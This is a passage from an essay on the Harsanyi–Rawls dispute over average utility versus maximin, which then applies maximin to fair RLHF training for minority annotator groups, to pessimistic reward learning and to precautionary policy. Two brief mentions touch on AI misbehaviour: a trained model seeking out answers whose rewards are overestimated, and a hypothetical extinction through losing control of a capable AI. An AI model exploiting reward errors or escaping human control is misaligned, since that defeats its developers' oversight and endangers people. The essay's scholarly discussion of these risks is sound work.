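Harsanyi had another defence of probabilities in the original position, and Rawls's complaint about missing evidence does not apply to it. The equiprobability assumption can express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight, rather than an estimate of how likely each position is. A person judges a society impartially by choosing as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members.

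In a short 1953 paper, Harsanyi introduced the idea of a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. William Vickrey had already proposed it in 1945, though Arrow remarks that later writers overlooked this. The chooser's expected utility equals the society's average, so the average utility principle follows, as it did for Rawls's newcomer.

In 1955 Harsanyi reached a similar result without using a veil. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the theorem in terms of what is good for each person and what is good overall. Suppose that both obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that one prospect is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Then overall goodness is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

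Two coin tosses show why a defender of the worst-off has to reject the second assumption. In the first, heads gives Ann and Bob a utility of 1 each and tails gives them both 0. In the second, heads gives 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and tails does the reverse. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 in both tosses, so by the second assumption the tosses are equally good. But the second toss is certain to leave somebody at 0, while the first has an even chance of leaving nobody at 0. Anyone who judges outcomes by the worst-off person will probably prefer the first toss, and so must hold that a prospect can be better overall without being better for anyone. Many egalitarians accept this implication, though it is awkward.

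The two principles can lead to very different choices. Suppose society X has three members with utility 10 each, and society Y has members with 9, 30 and 30. The average is 10 in X and 23 in Y, so the average utility principle ranks Y higher. Maximin ranks X higher because its worst-off member has 10 rather than 9, even though the other two members would each have 20 more in Y.

Arrow showed that one can get from one verdict to the other by making the chooser more averse to risk. For this purpose, the figures have to be something like incomes, which don't yet reflect anyone's attitude to risk. Let the chooser's utility from a level u be u^(1−α)/(1−α), where a higher α means more caution (α = 1 needs a logarithm instead). Arrow used an equivalent formula in which his parameter is α − 1. For α above 1, summing over the members gives X the higher total when

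3 × 10^(1−α) < 9^(1−α) + 2 × 30^(1−α),

which happens once α exceeds about 11.4. The table gives the level that would be exactly as good as Y if everyone had it.

| α | Equal level as good as Y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 11.8 |
| 11.4 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 9.2 |

As α grows without limit, the figure falls to 9, the level of Y's worst-off member. Maximin is therefore a limiting case of Harsanyi's approach, and a very extreme one. If the figures are incomes in tens of thousands of dollars, even someone with an α of 11.4 would prefer a guaranteed $97,000 to a coin toss between $90,000 and any fortune, however large.

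### What do the utilities measure?

Harsanyi averages von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from people's choices between gambles. Rawls objected that such choices express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the choices show how much things matter to people. He said that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, a poor bet in money terms, does so because winning $1,000 is at least a thousand times as important to them as losing $5.

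The same person might simply enjoy lotteries. Amartya Sen and John Weymark developed this point into the now standard objection to Harsanyi's theorems. Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and a cautious person is indifferent between a certain level of 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. That person's choices are consistent with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Maximising the average of such utilities gives extra weight to people who are badly off, which the classical utilitarians did not intend.

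Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that the word "well-being" probably had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one, and the dispute is mostly about words. That may be right about the name "utilitarianism", but whether a person's willingness to gamble should affect how much other people owe them is still a substantive question.

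An average also requires comparing the size of one person's gain with that of another's loss. Harsanyi thought we do this by imagining ourselves in someone else's position with their tastes. For example, to judge whether it is fair to serve a dormitory a great deal of fish, we have to ask whether the students like fish. He believed that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so such comparisons have a definite meaning, even though we often get them wrong. Arrow was more doubtful, and noted that maximin requires knowing only who is worse off than whom. But he also saw a drawback to maximin. Someone who gets little pleasure from anything may be the worst-off person, and so determine policy for everybody else, even though extra income does them hardly any good.

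### Between the two positions

The parties can accept equal chances without ranking societies by a simple average. In 2017 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed that they do this by giving more weight to the worse outcomes. *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung 2022) describes the resulting principle as giving more weight to the well-being of the worse-off but some weight to everyone's. One version of Buchak's rule gives weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 to the worst-off, middle and best-off members of a three-person society. Y then scores 18.3 and X only 10. X would score higher only if the worst-off member's weight were above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. Buchak wants the parties to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and it is hard to believe that a weight that high is reasonable.

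So the result depends heavily on how one sets up the choice. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that this is because the two models express different moral ideals. Rawls wanted to represent impartiality between separate people who owe each other reciprocity, so he left probabilities out. Harsanyi wanted to represent an impersonal concern for everyone's interests, and an equal chance of being anyone does that well. In Moehler's view, we can't use decision theory to decide which ideal to accept.

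This fits Rawls's later defense of the difference principle, but it gives little support to maximin as a rule of choice. If reciprocity is the real reason for the difference principle, it supports the principle directly, and the parties' caution adds nothing. Reciprocity also doesn't help with the education case, which is a problem for the difference principle however one arrives at it.

Harsanyi still thought economists could use maximin as an approximation when studying income taxes, because it needs few comparisons between people and doesn't depend on the exact shape of their utility functions. If a maximin study puts the best top rate at 50 per cent, a utilitarian can conclude that the rate should be no higher, and presumably a little lower. But the utilitarian rate can be much lower. In the earlier tax example, grants to the worst-off peak at a rate of 50 per cent, while average utility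 peaks at 25 per cent if there are as many earners as recipients and each person's utility is the logarithm of their income.

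## How is maximin used in AI alignment and precautionary policy?

Some developers of AI language models now use maximin by training models to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. Developers have no common unit for how well a model serves different people, whereas economists who study taxes can measure everyone's income in dollars. Maximin also comes up when developers are unsure what people value and when governments face dangers of unknown probability.

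### Training for the worst-served group

Developers commonly fit a language model to people's wishes by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score r. They assume that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

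1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))),

so an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73 per cent of the time. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

A single reward model gives each answer one score, even when people disagree about it. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. The reward model predicted the second group's choices with an accuracy of 0.704 when the groups were equal in size, 0.488 when the first group was twice as large, and 0.42 when it was ten times as large. Random guessing would score 0.5, so at ten to one the reward model favoured the answer the minority disliked more often than not.

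Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this objective instead:

maximise over π: min over u of E[r_u(y)] − β D(π, π₀).

π is the language model in training, u is a group of annotators and r_u is the reward model for that group. D measures how far π has moved from the original model π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for this movement. The minimum is over groups of people, as in the difference principle, so the objective is an equity criterion and needs a defence based on fairness.

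The method starts with a rough reward model for each group. The developers assign each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that annotator's choices, refit each reward model to its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. They then find the group with the lowest average reward under the current language model, adjust the language model slightly to raise that group's reward, and repeat.

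On one dataset, the maximin model's answers beat the original model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0 per cent by the second's. A model trained on a single reward from a ten-to-one mix of the two groups' preferences scored 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. Maximin therefore did much better for the second group, the minority, without making the majority worse off. But GPT-4 was also the judge, there were only 50 test prompts, and the comparison probably overstates the maximin model's advantage, since the experiment drew its annotators equally from both groups. Single-reward training on an equal mix scored 56.0 and 52.0 per cent, which reduces the maximin model's advantage with the second group from 15 points to 8.

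Maximin training works less well for a very small minority because a small group supplies little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated a smaller experiment in which the majority wants positive film reviews and the minority wants short ones. Maximin training brought the minority close to parity only when its share was about 20 per cent or more. The objective protects a group of any size, but training depends on that group's reward model, and a handful of comparisons produces a bad one. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use everyone's data to learn a set of traits that people care about, and the minority's own data only to estimate how much it cares about each. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent. It should help less with a minority that cares about something nobody else does.

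Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three ways of combining the groups' rewards: the mean, the minimum, and an adaptive scheme that gives every group some weight but more to those that have done badly so far. They trained small language models to match the predicted survey answers of various countries and American demographic groups. The adaptive scheme improved the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with the mean. On the survey of countries, it also gave the worst group a higher score than the minimum rule did in all three models, probably because training with the minimum rule uses one group's reward at a time and discards the others. This is a problem with the training method, so someone who accepts maximin as a goal could still use the adaptive scheme to pursue it.

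The two diverged in one case, when one of the models ranked survey answers for American groups. The minimum rule produced a score of 0.294 for the worst group and an average of 0.434, compared with 0.285 and 0.499 under the adaptive scheme. The minimum rule's result is better by the maximin standard because its worst-group score is 0.009 higher, even though its average is 0.065 lower.

Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by serving groups separately. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) sorted the comparisons of 60 simulated raters into three clusters and fitted a reward model to each. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. This approach is a good option for matters of style, such as answer length, but helps less when one group objects to what the model tells another.

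### Who counts as worst off?

Applying maximin to rewards has a more basic difficulty. The formula for an annotator's choice uses only the difference between two scores. If we add 5 to every score in one group's reward model, it predicts the same choices, so we can't determine from the data which version is right.

| | Group A | Group B | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
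| Model Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model X, with 5 added for B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Model Y, with 5 added for B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

Model Y ranks higher under maximin on the original scores, but X ranks higher after the constant is added, although nobody's preferences have changed. X has the higher average both times, because the constant raises both models' averages equally. As Arrow noted, applying maximin requires knowing who is worse off than whom, but comparisons between answers provide information only about the sizes of differences, not about levels.

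So somebody has to choose a zero for each group. If zero is the value each group gets from the original model, maximin prioritizes the group that has gained least from training, but a group that the original model served badly gets no extra help. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes an "outside option" worth 0 to every user. If that means getting no answer, the assumption seems wrong for some uses, since a person with an urgent medical question loses more from silence than a person passing the time. Srewa and colleagues score each group's match with its survey answers from 0 to 1, which gives a common scale but assumes that a poor match is equally bad for everyone. The choice of convention can determine which group the training protects, and collecting more comparisons won't show whether that choice was right.

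### The case for averaging

Aouad and colleagues want models to maximise the population's average utility, and justify this with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. They also show that standard RLHF doesn't do this. Suppose 70 per cent of users slightly prefer an answer to the outside option and give it a utility of 1, while 30 per cent strongly object and give it −10. The average utility is −2.3, so a utilitarian would reject the answer. But the first group chooses it over the outside option 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never, so it wins about 51 per cent of all comparisons. A single reward model therefore gives it a positive score, however strongly the 30 per cent object.

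Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, standard reward learning ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This works more like a vote than a sum of utilities. The poor treatment of minorities under a single reward model is therefore weak evidence against utilitarianism, because averaging utilities would often favor a minority that cares a lot.

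The two views still conflict when the minority is small enough. If only 5 per cent of users object, the average utility of the answer is 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, and the utilitarian accepts it. Maximin still rules it out because of the 5 per cent, if everyone's utilities share a zero point.

Utilitarians have trouble with the data too, because they generally cannot recover average utility from pooled comparisons. A mild preference and a strong one can produce much the same choices. Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically about the average. In a simulation based on real users, their method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But the assumption fails in the 70–30 example, where their method would also choose the majority's preference.

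### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

One could instead ask people which rule an AI system should follow without telling them how they will fare under it. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, did this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees in a game, where some positions were much more productive than others. The other three members were computer players, though participants in most of the studies thought they were human. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the group's total harvest. Only some participants knew their position when they chose.

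In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the fifth, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect of the veil. The wording may therefore matter a lot, although this study had only 235 participants.

After the game, participants moved to a new position and chose again, knowing what that position was. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged behind the veil kept that choice when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start. Among people who had chosen the larger total behind the veil, only 29 per cent kept that choice when it went against their own interest.

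Harsanyi and Arrow had read Rawls as relying on fear of a bad outcome. But in the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' stated reasons explained 51.2 per cent. Participants gave these reasons after choosing, so some may be rationalisations. Oddly, the veil had an effect even in the fourth study, where participants knew they were playing with bots and had nobody to be fair to.

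The experiments support giving some priority to the worst-off, but not necessarily maximin. Participants couldn't choose a high total with a guaranteed floor, the clear favourite in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's laboratory experiments. The number of trees also has an obvious zero, so the result doesn't help a developer who has only comparisons between answers.

### The worst case over values

A developer may be unsure which reward function is the right one, even for a single person. A cautious developer can list the candidates and choose the act whose lowest score across them is highest. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a version of this called *pessimism*, which researchers use when they train on a fixed set of comparisons. Many reward models may fit the data almost equally well. The researchers collect those that fit well enough into a set C and value a language model π at

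V(π) = min over r in C of E[r(y)].

Suppose the data are consistent with a reward between 0.6 and 0.8 for a familiar kind of answer, and between 0.1 and 1.5 for an unusual one. The unusual answer has the higher midpoint (0.8 against 0.7), but maximin chooses the familiar one because its lowest possible reward is higher (0.6 against 0.1). This is sensible because a model trained to seek high scores will tend to find the answers whose rewards the developers have overestimated. The rule has the same form as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, with a set of reward functions in place of a set of probability distributions, and it becomes less cautious as new data shrink the set.

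The same rule is much harder to defend for moral theories. Suppose two theories each score act A at 90 and act B at 40, while a third scores A at −1,000 and B at −999. Maximin picks B. The third theory gives both acts their lowest scores, so its scores alone determine the choice, even if they barely differ and the chooser thinks the theory is almost certainly false. No test can rule out an extreme moral theory in the way that data can rule a badly fitting reward model out of the set C.

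We could rescale the scores so that each theory's highest-ranked act gets 1 and its lowest-ranked act gets 0. If only A and B are available, both then have a minimum of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. The rule is more attractive when there is a compromise, such as an act C that scores 0.6 on the first two theories and 0.5 on the third. Maximin picks C, and a committee whose members held the three theories might well accept it as fair. But like Savage's argument about groups with different opinions, this gives a single person who is unsure which theory is right no reason to use the rule.

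### Precaution under uncertainty

A government deciding whether to permit a dangerous technology is closer to Wald's problem, since it must act without knowing the true state of the world. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This *precautionary principle* doesn't specify which measures a government should take.

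The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used maximin to make the precautionary principle more definite in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He limited the rule to cases that meet Rawls's three conditions: probabilities are unreliable, the potential gains are unimportant, and some possible outcomes are unacceptable. He added a fourth condition, that only realistic threats count, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. Gardiner thinks this fits both ordinary insurance and climate change, where people mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule of this kind captures our intuitions about precaution, and that a range of practices does so better.

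The fourth condition is essential, because with enough imagination one can trace a catastrophe back to almost any act. But it also reintroduces judgments of probability, since a government that dismisses a threat as unrealistic has judged it too unlikely to matter, even if it never assigns a number.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulating and not regulating both create risks, so the principle forbids both. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein does defend maximin for some catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities.

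The philosopher Catriona McKinnon reaches a similar conclusion about climate change from Rawls's theory of justice. The worst case if we take precautions is that we waste money, while the worst case if we don't is a climate catastrophe that leaves some future people far worse off than the wasted money would leave anyone. She argues that because justice requires making the worst-off as well off as possible, we must take precautions even without knowing the probabilities. But her argument moves from maximising the position of the worst-off people to maximising the outcome in the worst possible state of the world, and the first doesn't imply the second. Someone who accepts the difference principle could instead maximise the *expected* position of the worst-off group, which would require probabilities.

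Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, proposes basing precaution on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A catastrophe would leave people very badly off, so prioritarians place great importance on preventing one, but they can still weigh its probability and the cost of prevention. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown chances, and that one can adapt the argument to give worst cases extra weight without considering only them.

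### When every option could end in catastrophe

Gardiner's conditions assume that at least one option is safe. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example in which no option is safe. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm that the iron would do to animals drinking the water.

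| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing, and Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. But it depends on the state in which nobody can save the lake. Even if we were 90 per cent sure that iron would work, under this rule we would let the lake die to spare the animals in case the lake was doomed. Under minimax regret, the choice is to use the iron, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

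Decisions about advanced AI could have the same structure. Suppose that building a very capable system might lead to human extinction because people lose control of it, and that not building it might lead to extinction because people have no defence against an engineered pandemic. If extinction is the worst outcome of both choices and equally bad in each, maximin ranks them as equal, whether the chances are 50 per cent and 1 per cent or the other way round. We could break the tie by comparing smaller costs, such as the money spent on a pause before the pandemic arrives. But then, as with the lake, a minor difference between two outcomes that both end in extinction would decide the choice.

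Gardiner's version avoids this mistake because it doesn't apply. Neither choice guarantees an acceptable minimum, so his conditions aren't met. His fourth condition might make the principle apply after all, by ruling out one of the catastrophes as unrealistic, but the result then depends heavily on how probable a threat must be to count as realistic. Suppose the cutoff is one in a thousand. If experts raise their estimate of the pandemic route from 0.9 to 1.1 in a thousand, the principle no longer applies, whereas before the change it required not building, almost regardless of what would be given up.

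Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does better here because it can use rough information. For example, the chance of extinction might be between 1 and 20 per cent if we build the system and between 0.1 and 5 per cent if we don't. If only survival counts, the lowest expected utilities are 0.80 and 0.95, so the rule favours not building. If better safety research lowered the first range to between 1 and 4 per cent, the rule would favour building. The debate would then be about the upper ends of the ranges, which evidence can sometimes change. If we can't narrow either range at all, the lowest expected utility is 0 for both choices, and they tie again.
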